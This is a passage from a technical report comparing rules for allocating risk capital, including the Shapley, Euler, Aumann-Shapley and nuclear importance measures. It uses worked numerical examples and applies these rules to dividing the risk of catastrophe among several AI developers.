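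The Shapley rule and the equal split give different results when there are three lines. Adding an independent line C with a standard deviation of 12 brings the bank's total to 13 and the diversification benefit to 6. The equal split allocates 1, 2 and 10 to A, B and C. The Shapley shares are about 1.35, 1.99 and 9.67, while the Euler shares are 0.69, 1.23 and 11.08. A small line's share is much larger under the Shapley rule than under the Euler rule because the line comes first in a third of the orders, where it is allocated its full stand-alone risk.

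Shapley shares also depend on how the bank divides itself into units. If it splits B into two identical departments, A's share falls from 2 to 1.87, though no position has changed. A's Euler share stays at 1.8, because the Euler rule satisfies Kalkbrener's linearity axiom. Csóka and Pintér doubt that this is a clear advantage. They call it "a strange and strong assumption" that a division's share should not depend on how the rest of the firm is divided.

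The number of groups is another difficulty because it doubles with every added line. Twenty lines require more than a million risk calculations. Scaringi and Bianchetti compared the main rules on realistic trading portfolios and found that a bank can instead randomly sample the orders in which lines are added, so that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of lines. They judged the Shapley rule the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties and the amount of computation required. It can produce negative shares, which managers find hard to interpret, so Scaringi and Bianchetti also proposed adjustments that remove these and keep the total unchanged.

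The Shapley rule has one clear advantage for AI because it treats each developer as either present or absent, so nobody has to define what it means to enlarge a developer by one per cent. But it needs a risk estimate for every possible group of developers, including groups that have never existed by themselves. With ten developers, that means 1,023 estimates.

### Growing all the lines together

The Aumann-Shapley share, which averages a line's marginal contribution while all the lines grow together, is for line A

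$$K_A=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_A}(t,t)\,dt.$$

For the independent lines, A's marginal contribution is 1.8 at both half size ($4.5/2.5$) and full size ($9/5$), so the shares are the Euler shares of 1.8 and 3.2. The Shapley rule approaches the same answer as the bank cuts both lines into smaller and smaller pieces and adds the pieces in random order.

| Rule | A (correlation 0) | B (correlation 0) | Sum | A (correlation 0.5) | B (correlation 0.5) | Sum |
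|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With-without | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.08 | 3.08 | 5.17 |
| With-without, scaled up | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 2.45 | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| Shapley | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 3.54 | 6.08 |
| Aumann-Shapley and Euler | 1.80 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 2.47 | 3.62 | 6.08 |

Once the correlation reaches 0.5, the rules that add up nearly agree, since there is less diversification benefit to argue over.

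### Three kinds of fairness that conflict

Csóka and Pintér asked whether any rule could meet three requirements at once when the risk measure is coherent:

- Core compatibility: the shares are always in the core.
- Equal treatment: lines that add the same risk pay the same, which is the symmetry that Denault wanted.
- Strong monotonicity: if a line's stand-alone risk and its contribution to every group stay the same or fall, its share does not rise.

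Csóka and Pintér proved that, for coherent measures, no rule can combine full allocation, equal treatment, strong monotonicity and core compatibility. They extend a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young to show that only the Shapley rule satisfies the first three. A single case in which the Shapley rule violates core compatibility then completes the proof.

For example, suppose a bank holds capital equal to its worst possible loss, which is a coherent measure. Two lines each lose 6 in a storm, and a third, a hedge, gains 6, so the bank's worst loss is 6. The Shapley rule charges each losing line 5 and credits the hedge 4. One losing line and the hedge are therefore charged 1 together, although they would need no capital as a separate firm. The Euler rule gives the only allocation in the core, which charges each losing line 6 and credits the hedge 6.

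The Euler rule instead breaks equal treatment, as the flood and strike example showed, and strong monotonicity, as an example of a bank with two scenarios shows. In the first year, A would lose 2 and B 9 in the first scenario, and A would lose 9 and B nothing in the second. The worst total loss is 11, and A's Euler share is 2, its part of that loss. The next year, A would lose nothing and B 10 in the first scenario, and A would lose 5 and B 6 in the second. The worst total is still 11, but A's Euler share rises from 2 to 5 even though its stand-alone risk falls from 9 to 5 and its with-without contribution falls from 2 to 1. Its Shapley share falls from 5.5 to 3.

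Core compatibility and strong monotonicity conflict even without equal treatment. If some rule met both, averaging it over every way of relabelling the lines would produce a rule that met all three requirements, which is impossible. This conflict gives managers a reason to misreport. In Csóka and Pintér's example with five divisions, the core contains only one allocation. If one division then reports a result that is worse by 3 in one of 19 scenarios, the core again contains only one allocation, so any rule that stays in the core must reward the worse report by lowering that division's capital by 1.

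To test how often the conflict matters, Balog, Bátyi and colleagues (2014) simulated 100,000 firms with three units and 100,000 with four in *Properties of risk capital allocation methods*. They used random correlations, measured risk as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, and counted how often each rule's shares were in the core. They also worked through one case by hand, with three units whose stand-alone risks are 10, 10 and 100 and whose combined risk is 107.

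| Rule | Shares in the worked case | In the core, three units | In the core, four units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to stand-alone risk | 8.9, 8.9, 89.2 | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| Proportional to covariance with the firm | −8.7, −8.3, 124.0 | 80.8% | 73.5% |
| With-without, scaled up | 2.4, 2.4, 102.3 | 20.3% | 6.7% |
| Cost gap | 6.4, 6.4, 94.2 | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Shapley | 6.5, 6.5, 94.0 | 59.3% | 39.6% |
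| Nucleolus | 6, 6, 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Euler | 3, 4, 100 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are for normally distributed returns. With heavier tails, the covariance rule's percentage dropped to 57.8% for three units, while the Shapley rule's hardly changed. The cost gap rule charges each unit its with-without contribution, then divides the remainder, giving more to units whose groups have more unexplained risk. The nucleolus, also from game theory, makes the smallest saving of any group as large as possible. It satisfies core compatibility and equal treatment but not strong monotonicity.

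In the worked example, the first two units add the same risk to every group they join, but the Euler rule assigns them 3 and 4. Balog and colleagues therefore preferred the Shapley rule and the nucleolus, which each meet two of the three requirements. None of the requirements covers one advantage of the Euler rule, its signals about growth. A bank that uses the allocation to decide where to expand therefore has good reason to weigh the rules differently from one that uses it to set bonuses.

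### Eleven rules from finance

The proofs so far concern well-behaved risk measures, but actual capital rules contain floors, fixed amounts and sudden surcharges. In *RiskTrace*, Sui and Tang (2026) examined eleven rules that set capital, collateral or valuation adjustments in banking, derivatives and insurance. For each one, they proved whether the shares add up to the total under each of three methods: the Euler rule, the Shapley rule and path integration (their name for the Aumann-Shapley calculation).

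| Rule | Euler | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel internal models for trading risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| VaR and expected shortfall from listed scenarios | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| SPAN, collateral for futures | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Basel charge for counterparties' changing credit quality | In part | In part | In part | Square roots near zero |
| Basel standard formula for trading risk | No | No | In part | Sudden switches |
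| SIMM, collateral for privately traded derivatives | No | In part | In part | Surcharge for concentration |
| Basel output floor, a minimum for modelled capital | No | Yes | Yes | Fixed amounts from outside |
| Basel formula for derivatives exposures | No | In part | Yes | Fixed collateral |
| Valuation adjustments for derivatives | No | Yes | Yes | Collateral thresholds |
| Solvency II, for European insurers | No | In part | Yes | Fixed pools and tax items |
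| Interest-rate risk in ordinary banking | No | Yes | Yes | Fixed limits |

The Euler rule works fully on three of the capital-charge formulas, works partly on one and fails on seven. Path integration fails on one. The Shapley rule never fails outright, but on three formulas it works only for some portfolios, because removing a trade can make the charge undefined, for example by requiring the square root of a negative number.

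Three small examples explain most of the table. Each has two trades of size 1, with $w_1$ and $w_2$ for their sizes.

**A kink.** The charge is the larger of $w_1$ and $w_2$, which is 1. As with the tie between the flood and the strike, any division of the 1 is a valid Euler allocation. The Shapley rule gives each trade a half. Both with-without contributions are zero, because removing either trade leaves the charge at 1. Euler shares still add up to the charge at a kink if the bank chooses one consistent set of slopes. If it uses each trade's slope for growth, it charges each trade 1, which adds up to 2. Balog and colleagues give a case where shares calculated this way are 9 and 7, although the total charge is 9.

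**A fixed offset.** The charge is the larger of $2+w_1+w_2$ and $1+3w_1+2w_2$. At full size the second formula applies and the charge is 6. The slopes are 3 and 2, so the Euler shares sum to 5 and miss the fixed 1 in that formula. As the trades grow from zero, the first formula applies for the first third of the way, with slopes of 1 and 1, and the second applies after that. The Aumann-Shapley shares are therefore

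$$\tfrac13(1,1)+\tfrac23(3,2)=\left(\tfrac73,\tfrac53\right),$$

which sum to 4. For the Shapley rule, the charge is 2 with no trades, 4 with the first alone, 3 with the second alone and 6 with both. The first trade's share is $\tfrac12(4-2)+\tfrac12(6-3)=2.5$, and the second's is 1.5. These also sum to 4.

Sui and Tang describe both results as exact because the trades raise the charge by 4 from its starting level of 2. Neither method allocates that initial 2, so the bank still has to decide how to divide it. Past data can create the same problem. Suppose capital is 1.5 times the average of an old position of 3 and a present position of 1. Capital is then 3, but 2.25 of it comes from the old position and would remain even if the bank sold everything today.

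In this example, the charge for two trades of sizes $w_1$ and $w_2$ switches from $w_1+w_2$ to $2w_1+w_2$ once the first trade is at least as large as the second. When both sizes are 1, the charge is 3, but making the first trade very slightly smaller would cut it to about 2. The charge has no slope at that point, so neither the Euler rule nor path integration gives an answer. The Shapley rule still works because it needs only the charges for no trades, each trade alone and both together. These are 0, 2, 1 and 3, so the first trade's share is 2 and the second's is 1. A charge on AI developers that jumped when a model crossed a capability threshold would have the same defect.

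Concentration surcharges cause a different error. They make part of the SIMM charge grow faster than the positions, so doubling a large position multiplies that part of the charge by about 2.8. The Euler shares of that part sum to 1.5 times its actual size. The Aumann-Shapley shares sum to its actual size because they average in the lower rates that apply at smaller position sizes.

These results apply to formalised versions of the eleven rules. Sui and Tang had to infer or leave out at least one element of each rule, and they do not claim that the results carry over unchanged to a bank's own software. The slopes can still be useful where the Euler column has a "no". In the fixed-offset example, the slopes of 3 and 2 don't add up to the charge, but they are the correct effects of small changes and also what the bank would save by removing each trade.

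### Does a firm need to allocate capital at all?

In 1998 the economists Phillips, Cummins and Allen questioned whether these shares serve any purpose in pricing, and argued that an insurer should not allocate capital by line. If an insurer fails, it fails on all of its policies, so the risk of default lowers the price of each line in the same proportion, and the insurer can calculate the reduction from the risk of the whole firm. Myers and Read replied that this model leaves out the cost of holding capital. An insurer pays tax on the returns from its capital and bears other costs of holding it, and its premiums have to recover them. A line that requires more capital should contribute more towards these costs, or policyholders in safer lines will subsidise those in riskier ones.

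In *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies*, a reply to Myers and Read's paper of the same main title, Gründl and Schmeiser (2007) showed that an insurer in Myers and Read's own framework can price its contracts without dividing capital among lines. They also found that when there are costs to recover, the proposed division may produce inappropriate prices. Their objection is strong for pricing, since an insurer can compare its whole business with and without a contract. It is weaker where a firm uses the shares as limits, because a head office that wants several managers to keep the firm's total risk below 5 has to give each of them a limit.

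Bauer and Zanjani (2011), in *The Marginal Cost of Risk, Risk Measures, and Capital Allocation*, objected that economic theory rarely determines which risk measure to use. The usual method is to choose one, such as expected shortfall, and then calculate its slopes. They started instead from a profit-maximising insurer with risk-averse customers, and calculated what each customer's risk costs the firm.

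The correct allocation rule depends on who suffers if the insurer fails. If a guarantee scheme protects customers completely, they do not care how much capital the insurer holds. Only the regulator's minimum then pushes the insurer to hold capital, and the Euler rule applied to the regulator's risk measure is correct. If there is no guarantee and no binding regulation, only the customers' losses matter, and the right shares depend on how much each customer's claims reduce what the others recover. In intermediate cases, the correct rule is a weighted average of the two.

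An invented example shows how far this can be from expected shortfall. An insurer has €90 million of assets and fails in two equally likely scenarios. In the first, customer group A claims €80 million and B €20 million. In the second, A claims €100 million and B €900 million. Expected shortfall assigns A €180 million of the €1,100 million claimed across both scenarios, or 16%. But the insurer pays out the same €90 million in each, and A receives 80% of it in the first and 10% in the second. If customers value a euro equally in both scenarios, A's share is the average, 45%. The two methods agree only if customers value a euro ten times as much in the second scenario as in the first. Expected shortfall gives the worst outcome too little weight if they value it more than that, and too much if they value it less.

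This criticism applies to the choice of measure, not the Euler rule itself. Bauer and Zanjani show that the rule gives the correct shares when the firm applies it to the right measure, but that measure depends on customers' preferences, which a firm can hardly observe. They acknowledge that their solution offers practitioners little consolation, and that a firm can at least calculate shares using the Euler rule with a standard measure. They also point out that a regulator faces a different economic problem from an owner's and so may need a different measure. For catastrophic AI risk, a regulator would have to decide how much more weight to give a disaster with a million deaths than one with a thousand before dividing the risk.

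## Worked calculations for one catastrophe with several possible sources

The allocation rules come from firms whose losses vary in size from year to year, whereas catastrophic losses are zero in nearly every year. Suppose two AI developers, X and Y, could each cause a catastrophe, and the annual probability is 1% for X and 2% for Y. These probabilities are illustrative. The calculations are original to this report unless a source is named. The result depends mostly on what happens when both developers cause a catastrophe, and on how we define an increase in a developer's size.

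### Case 1: the harm can happen only once

Some catastrophes can happen only once. If one event has already destroyed a civilisation, a second adds nothing. The total is then the probability of at least one event:

$$P(X\text{ or }Y)=P(X)+P(Y)-P(X\text{ and }Y).$$

If the events are independent, both happen in 0.02% of years and the total is 2.98%. But they might share a cause. Suppose attackers try to misuse both developers' models. In 1% of years they could succeed with either model, and in another 1% only with Y's. X's event then happens only when Y's does, and the total is 2%. We will call these events nested.

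| Rule (% a year) | X, independent | Y, independent | Sum | X, nested | Y, nested | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| With-without | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With-without, scaled up | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.98 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shapley | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Dependence between the sources lowers the total risk here, whereas correlation between a bank's business lines raises it. A bank takes both losses when two disasters coincide, but a harm that can happen only once is no worse for having two causes. When the sources are independent, the diversification benefit is only 0.02 of a percentage point out of 3, so the allocation rules give nearly the same results.

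They differ a lot when the events are nested. X's with-without contribution is zero because without X the attackers would use Y's model. If the two models were equally useful to them, both contributions would be zero, although the total would still be 2%. Each of several similar developers could then truthfully say that its own withdrawal would not change the risk.

The Shapley rule avoids this problem. For a harm that can happen only once, it treats every order of arrival as equally likely and attributes the harm to the first source capable of causing it. The rule therefore splits the probability of each scenario equally among the sources that could cause the harm in it. In the nested case, X's share is half of the 1% probability that both models would work. A regulator with a list of scenarios could calculate the shares in one pass, without a separate risk estimate for every possible group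 of developers. The hard part would be determining which developers could cause the harm in each scenario, which the list would still have to show.

If the regulator does not know how the events are related, it can still put limits on the total. The probability of at least one event cannot be lower than the larger of the two probabilities, and it cannot be higher than their sum:

$$\max\{P(X),P(Y)\}\le P(X\text{ or }Y)\le \min\{1,\;P(X)+P(Y)\}.$$

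The total for X and Y therefore lies between 2% (nested) and 3% (mutually exclusive), whatever the dependence. If the regulator allows X 1% and Y 2%, the total cannot exceed 3%, as long as neither makes the other more dangerous. Adding the limits this way works for any number of sources. To cap the total at one in a thousand, a regulator could allow ten developers one in ten thousand each, without knowing any correlations. These limits may be up to ten times stricter than necessary.

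Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) warn in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories, that assuming independence is riskier. They list fire, flooding, vibration and faulty manufacture among the common causes that can disable several parts of a system together, and note that such failures often dominate random ones. The error matters most for the probability that both events happen. For X and Y, this is 0.02% if they are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from zero to 1%, or up to fifty times the independent figure. A regulator that relied on two safeguards not failing together would need to know where in that range the actual probability lies.

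VaR and expected shortfall are poor measures of a harm that can happen only once. If the harm has size $H$ and total probability $p$, VaR at level $\alpha$ is zero when $p$ is at most $1-\alpha$ and $H$ when $p$ is higher. At the 97% level, the independent sources have a combined VaR of zero because their total probability, 2.98%, is just below 3%. If Y's probability rises from 2% to 2.1%, the total becomes 3.08% and VaR jumps to $H$. At the 97.5% level, X and Y each have a VaR of zero alone but $H$ together, so each has a with-without contribution of $H$, and the contributions add up to twice the total VaR.

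Expected shortfall rises smoothly, but only up to a point:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha=H\cdot\min\left\{1,\frac{p}{1-\alpha}\right\}.$$

At the 95% level, a total probability of 2.98% fills 59.6% of the worst 5% of cases, so expected shortfall is $0.596H$. At the 99% level, X alone fills the worst 1% of cases. Adding Y therefore leaves expected shortfall at $H$, as would adding a further source that raised the total probability to 50%. The with-without contributions of X and Y are both zero, and the Shapley rule gives each source half of $H$, though Y is twice as likely to cause the harm. The regulator can avoid this by choosing a level at which $p$ stays below $1-\alpha$, but expected shortfall is then the probability multiplied by a constant. For a single harm of fixed size, it is simpler to divide the probability itself.

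The Euler rule has a further difficulty because a harm that can happen only once is a capped loss, $\min\{L,H\}$, where $L$ is the total harm without the cap. Tasche shows how to divide the expected value of a capped loss among loans when investors bear a portfolio's losses only up to a limit. The method works if the limit grows in proportion to the loans, but the limit on a once-only catastrophe is fixed. If X's potential harm grows by one per cent, expected harm stays the same because the loss is already at the cap. If it shrinks by one per cent, expected harm falls because the loss is smaller in years when only X's event happens. For the independent sources, the slopes are therefore zero for growth, and 0.98% and 1.98% of $H$ for shrinkage, the same as the with-without contributions.

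### Case 2: the harms add up

Suppose each event kills one million people, and two million die if both happen. Expected deaths are 0.03 million a year, regardless of how the events depend on each other. The table shows expected shortfall in millions of deaths.

| Level | Mutually exclusive | Independent | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 97.5% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.00 |

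At the 95% level, the dependence between X and Y makes no difference. Deaths occur in at most 3% of years, so the worst 5% of years contain all of them, and expected shortfall is 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6. The Euler shares are each source's expected deaths multiplied by 20, which gives 0.2 for X and 0.4 for Y. A regulator using this level would not need a joint distribution, but it would learn nothing beyond expected harm. In particular, it would treat one disaster of two million deaths as equal to two separate disasters of one million each.

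Expected shortfall does not capture this because it is an average. Calderín-Ojeda, Chen and Tan (2026), in *Capital allocation and tail central moments*, suggest also dividing measures of how widely losses vary within the worst cases. One such measure is the variance of losses in the tail, and each source's share is the covariance of its loss with the total loss in the tail. In the worst 5% of years, the variance is 0.25 for the independent sources and 0.64 for the nested ones. X's share rises from 34% to 44% because X's event, when nested, always makes a disaster worse. The shares add up to the variance, but a source that offsets the others can have a negative share. A regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give the variance compared with the average.

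At the 99% level, the dependence between the sources matters a great deal. If the sources are nested, both events happen in all of the worst 1% of years, so expected shortfall is 2 and each source's Euler share is 1. Y also causes one million deaths in each year of another 1% of years, but those years fall outside the tail and don't increase its share.

If the sources are independent, the worst 1% of years consists of the 0.02% with both events and another 0.98% with one. But exactly one event happens in 2.96% of years, all with the same number of deaths, so it is unclear which of those years belong to the tail. Mohammed and Furman (2026), in *A tale of two allocations*, use a formula that takes the same fraction of every tied outcome, here $0.98/2.96$, or 33%. X's event happens alone in 0.98% of years, so its share is

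$$K_X=\frac{0.02+0.331\times0.98}{1}=0.34,$$

with all probabilities in percentage points. Y's share is 0.68, and together they make 1.02.

These shares add up to the total, but they are a poor guide to how the total changes when one source grows. If X's event killed slightly more than one million people, the years with X's event alone would rank above those with Y's and fill the rest of the tail, and X's slope would be 1.00. If it killed slightly fewer, the years with Y's event alone would fill the tail, and X's slope would be 0.02. X's share of 0.34 lies between these slopes and equals neither. Such ties are likely whenever a regulator describes catastrophes by a few round numbers.

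Choosing the level is therefore difficult. If it is low, the Euler rule simply assigns each source its expected harm, and the joint distribution isn't needed. A high level captures the disasters that matter most, but the total then depends on how often the events coincide, which is what we have the least evidence about.

### Case 3: making a source larger

In Case 2, enlarging a source meant more deaths per event. A developer could also grow by creating more chances for an event, for example by deploying more systems. This raises the source's hazard rate, which is the rate at which events arrive. A source with a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year causes at least one event within a year with probability $1-e^{-\lambda}$.

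Give X a rate of 0.01 and Y a rate of 0.02, and let the rates grow in proportion to the sources' sizes $u_X$ and $u_Y$. If the sources are independent, the probability of at least one event is

$$f(u_X,u_Y)=1-e^{-(0.01u_X+0.02u_Y)}.$$

At full size this is 2.955%. The slopes are $0.01e^{-0.03}$ and $0.02e^{-0.03}$, which give Euler shares of 0.970% and 1.941%. They add up to only 2.911%, because doubling both sources does not quite double the probability. The Aumann-Shapley rule averages each slope while both sources grow from zero:

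$$K_X=\int_0^1 0.01\,e^{-0.03t}\,dt=\frac{0.01}{0.03}\left(1-e^{-0.03}\right)=0.985\%.$$

Y's share is 1.970%, and the shares again add up to 2.955%.

The gap is small because the probabilities are small. Over a decade at the same rates, the total is 25.9% and the Euler shares add up to 22.2%. With rates of 0.5 and 1, the total is 77.7% but the shares add up to only 33.5%. When catastrophe is already likely, a small increase in one source's rate barely raises the total, so the Euler rule assigns too little of the risk to the most dangerous sources.

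A regulator can also divide the hazard rate instead of the probability. Rates of independent sources add exactly, so the Euler shares are 0.01 and 0.02. To keep the yearly probability below 3%, the regulator can convert 3% to a rate, $-\ln(0.97)=0.0305$, and allocate parts of it. This is the additive limit of Case 1 with a small correction.

Insurers have the same scaling problem, because writing more policies doesn't simply multiply the claims on existing ones. Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2016), in *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation*, model each line of insurance as a stream of separate claims plus a shock that affects all of the line's claims at once. As the line grows, the separate claims partly average out, while the effect of the shock grows in proportion to the line. In one example, two independent lines each expect one claim a year, and claims arrive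 at random. The standard deviation of the total number of claims is $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, but the true slopes, which measure how fast it rises as each line grows, add up to half of that, about 0.71.

They propose a simple remedy, which is to calculate the Euler shares as if the insurer could multiply its present losses, as it does when another company agrees to take a fixed percentage of every claim. The shares then add up, and they are in the core, meaning that no group of policies pays more than it would need alone. (The earlier description of this allocation as generally outside the core was mistaken. It is the Aumann-Shapley allocation that can fall outside.)

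In another of their examples, most of the risk in line 1 comes from separate claims and most of the risk in line 2 comes from a shock. Of the total of 1.058, the Aumann-Shapley rule allocates 0.190 to line 1 and 0.868 to line 2, while the proposed rule allocates 0.104 and 0.954. The Aumann-Shapley rule would allocate $0.190+0.434=0.624$ to all of line 1 and half of line 2 together, more than the 0.604 they would need as a separate firm. The proposed rule would allocate them 0.581.

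Boonen and colleagues prove that the Aumann-Shapley allocation stays in the core when the total is concave in the sizes, which here means that each further increase in the sources' sizes adds less to the total. The probability of at least one event has this property, so X and Y would have no reason to object to shares of 0.985% and 1.970%. But with VaR, the core is empty in their example of random claims. A small enough slice of the portfolio, like any source of rare catastrophes, has so low a chance of any claim that its VaR is zero, so any positive charge exceeds what it would need alone.

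They also note that their allocation remains useful for rare catastrophic risks, where the usual defence of the Euler rule fails. That defence assumes that the separate claims in a large portfolio average out, leaving only the proportional shocks, but a few possible catastrophes do not average out.

Whether an AI developer resembles an insurer or a bank depends on why its systems would fail. If each deployed system could fail independently, doubling the number of systems would roughly double the probability of an event, as when an insurer doubles its number of policies. If all the systems are copies of one model with one hidden flaw, they fail together or not at all, so doubling their number would leave the probability unchanged and double the harm, as when a bank doubles a loan. A real developer probably has some risk of each kind, so "one per cent larger" is ambiguous unless someone specifies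 which kind of risk grows.

### Case 4: systems that are dangerous only together

So far, neither source has made the other worse. Ferson and colleagues give an example in which the sources do interact. A fuel leak fills a closed space with vapour and an electrical spark ignites it, but neither would cause an explosion without the other. Two AI systems could combine in a similar way if one planned an attack and the other controlled the equipment needed to carry it out.

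Suppose systems X and Y are each harmless alone but together carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. Removing either one removes the whole risk, so each has a with-without contribution of 1%, and the contributions add up to twice the total risk. If the risk is $0.01\,u_Xu_Y$, where $u_X$ and $u_Y$ are the systems' sizes and full size is 1, the slopes at full size are also 1% each, so the Euler shares add up to 2% too. The Shapley and Aumann-Shapley rules both give each system 0.5%.

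No division satisfies the stand-alone condition. Each system's stand-alone risk is zero, so neither should have a positive share, but the shares have to add up to 1%. The guarantee from Case 1 also fails, since a regulator that tested the systems one at a time would find zero risk in each and miss the danger. The problem grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If each pair carried its own 0.1% risk, and no two of these events happened in the same year, the total risk would be 4.5%, even though every system would pass a test on its own. The with-without contributions would be 0.9% each and add up to 9%.

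Overlap and interaction can also cancel out in the sum of the contributions. Suppose that X alone carries a 1% risk and Y alone 2%, and that together they create a new 1% risk that never coincides with the others. If the original events are mutually exclusive, the total is 4%, and the with-without contributions are 2% and 3%, which add up to 5%. If the original events are nested, the total is 3%, and the contributions are 1% and 2%, the same as the stand-alone risks. The contributions then add up to the total, as they would if the sources neither overlapped nor interacted, so a regulator could not conclude from the sum that there was no interaction. If X's part of the overlap disappeared because Y fixed the shared flaw, the interaction would remain.

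### Two meanings of a share of the worst cases

Even when the total and the joint distribution are clear, "X's share of the worst cases" can mean two things. Mohammed and Furman compare them. One is the Euler share of expected shortfall as a percentage of the total, which gives more weight to cases with larger losses. The other calculates X's percentage of the loss in each bad case and then takes a plain average:

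$$\text{severity-weighted}=\frac{E[L_X\mid\text{tail}]}{E[L\mid\text{tail}]},\qquad \text{equally weighted}=E\!\left[\frac{L_X}{L}\;\middle|\;\text{tail}\right].$$

In Case 2, where the sources are nested, both events happen in half of the worst 2% of years, and X causes 1 million of the 2 million deaths. In the other half, only Y's event happens, causing 1 million deaths. X therefore causes an average of 0.5 million of the 1.5 million deaths per year, so its severity-weighted share is 33%. X causes 50% of the deaths in the first kind of year and none in the second, so its equally weighted share is 25%. This equals X's Shapley share of the once-only harm in Case 1 (0.5% out of 2%), because both calculations split each bad year equally among the sources involved.

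The gap between the two shares has an exact formula:

$$\text{severity-weighted}-\text{equally weighted}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(L,\;L_X/L\mid\text{tail})}{E[L\mid\text{tail}]}.$$

The severity-weighted share is therefore larger when X is responsible for a greater part of the larger disasters. In the example, dividing the covariance of 0.125 by the average loss of 1.5 gives the difference of about 8 percentage points. The insurer with two failure scenarios in the previous section had the same kind of gap.

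Mohammed and Furman prove that the two shares agree at every level beyond a given threshold only if X's expected percentage of the loss is the same for every size of loss beyond it. This condition holds when independent sources cause events of equal size at constant rates, as in Case 3, because the number of events from each source then follows a Poisson distribution. In Case 3, X causes on average one third of the events in a year, however many occur. Most other independent losses don't meet the condition unless the sources are alike in a particular way.

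They also limit the size of the gap. For losses that are never negative, it is at most half the standard deviation of the tail losses divided by their average. This limit is small if the worst cases are of similar size, but AI catastrophes might not be. Suppose that the tail contains two equally likely disasters, one million deaths caused by X and one billion caused by Y. X's severity-weighted share is 0.1% and its equally weighted share is 50%, so the gap equals the limit. A regulator that wanted to reduce deaths would prefer the severity-weighted share, but one that only wanted to avoid disasters above a certain size, no matter how far above, would prefer the equally weighted share.

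### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long had to divide the probability of an accident among its causes. They calculate that probability from the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and other parts, then rank the parts with formulas called importance measures. These measures suit a harm that can happen only once better than most banking formulas do, because they start from events that either happen or do not.

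The Birnbaum importance of a part is the slope of the accident probability with respect to the part's own failure probability. If failures are independent, it equals the probability of an accident when the part has failed minus the probability when the part works. In Case 1 it is 0.98 for X and 0.99 for Y. The values are nearly equal because the measure does not include the source's own probability of causing an event. Multiplying each value by that probability gives the with-without contributions, 0.98% for X and 1.98% for Y. Dividing these by the total accident probability gives the criticality importance.

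Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, recommends the differential importance measure, which always adds up to 100%. It takes the change in the accident probability caused by a small change in one part's failure probability, and divides it by the change caused by small changes in all of them:

$$\mathrm{DIM}_i=\frac{\dfrac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}\,dp_i}{\displaystyle\sum_j\dfrac{\partial F}{\partial p_j}\,dp_j}.$$

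Here $F$ is the accident probability and $p_i$ is the failure probability of part $i$. The user must specify how the probabilities change. If they all change by the same percentage, the measure is an Euler share, rescaled so that the shares add up to the whole.

| Measure, independent sources | X | Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.97 |
| Criticality | 32.9% | 66.4% | 99.3% |
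| Differential, equal changes | 49.7% | 50.3% | 100% |
| Differential, proportional changes | 33.1% | 66.9% | 100% |
| Fussell-Vesely | 33.6% | 67.1% | 100.7% |

The two differential rows would support different decisions. A safeguard that could cut either developer's probability by 0.1 percentage points would do almost equal good at X and Y, but one that could cut either probability by a tenth would do twice as much good at Y. The differential measure of a group is the sum of its members' measures, so a regulator could find a developer's share by adding up the measures of its models. Borgonovo points out that the Birnbaum and criticality measures are not defined for groups.

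The Fussell-Vesely importance in the last row is the probability that a part has failed, given that the accident has happened. When an accident needs several failures, the parts' values add up to more than 1, which is the double counting of Case 4. Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, calculate the values for a system with two parallel lines, each with a pump and a valve. The system fails only if both lines do. The values are 0.61 for each pump and 0.41 for each valve, which add up to 2.04.

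The Barlow-Proschan importance of a part is the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down, so it avoids double counting. In the same example, it is 0.3 for each pump and 0.2 for each valve. Borgonovo and Smith estimate it from simulated histories by noting which part failed when the system did. In one history, a valve failed after 2.76 hours and the pump in the other line failed after 5.43 hours, so the pump caused the system failure.

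*Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) notes that this measure equals the Shapley share when the parts' lifetimes are independent and follow the same distribution. With the constant rates of Case 3, the measure gives X one third and Y two thirds. X's Aumann-Shapley share of 0.985% is also the probability that a catastrophe happens within the year and X's event comes first, because the same integral gives both. A court or regulator could understand the share in this way without reference to developers growing by one per cent.

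*On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2011) extends the measure to parts whose lifetimes depend on each other, provided that no two parts fail at the same moment. A flaw shared by two AI models could break that condition, because one attack might exploit both at once.

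## Numerical tests of how stable the shares are

The examples in the previous section had few enough outcomes to list them all. A real bank has thousands of positions and can't do this, so it simulates thousands of scenarios with a model, records each business line's loss in every scenario, and calculates the shares from those losses. The shares therefore contain sampling error, and they can also move when the bank changes the confidence level, the allocation rule or the model.

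### Only the worst scenarios count

Suppose the bank simulates 10,000 years of independent, normally distributed losses for lines A and B. It then estimates A's Euler share of the 97.5% expected shortfall as A's average loss in the 250 years with the largest total losses. The true share is 4.2, and the estimate will typically miss it by about 0.16, or 4%. If the bank simulates only 1,000 years, the average covers only 25 years, and the typical error grows to about 0.5, or 12%.

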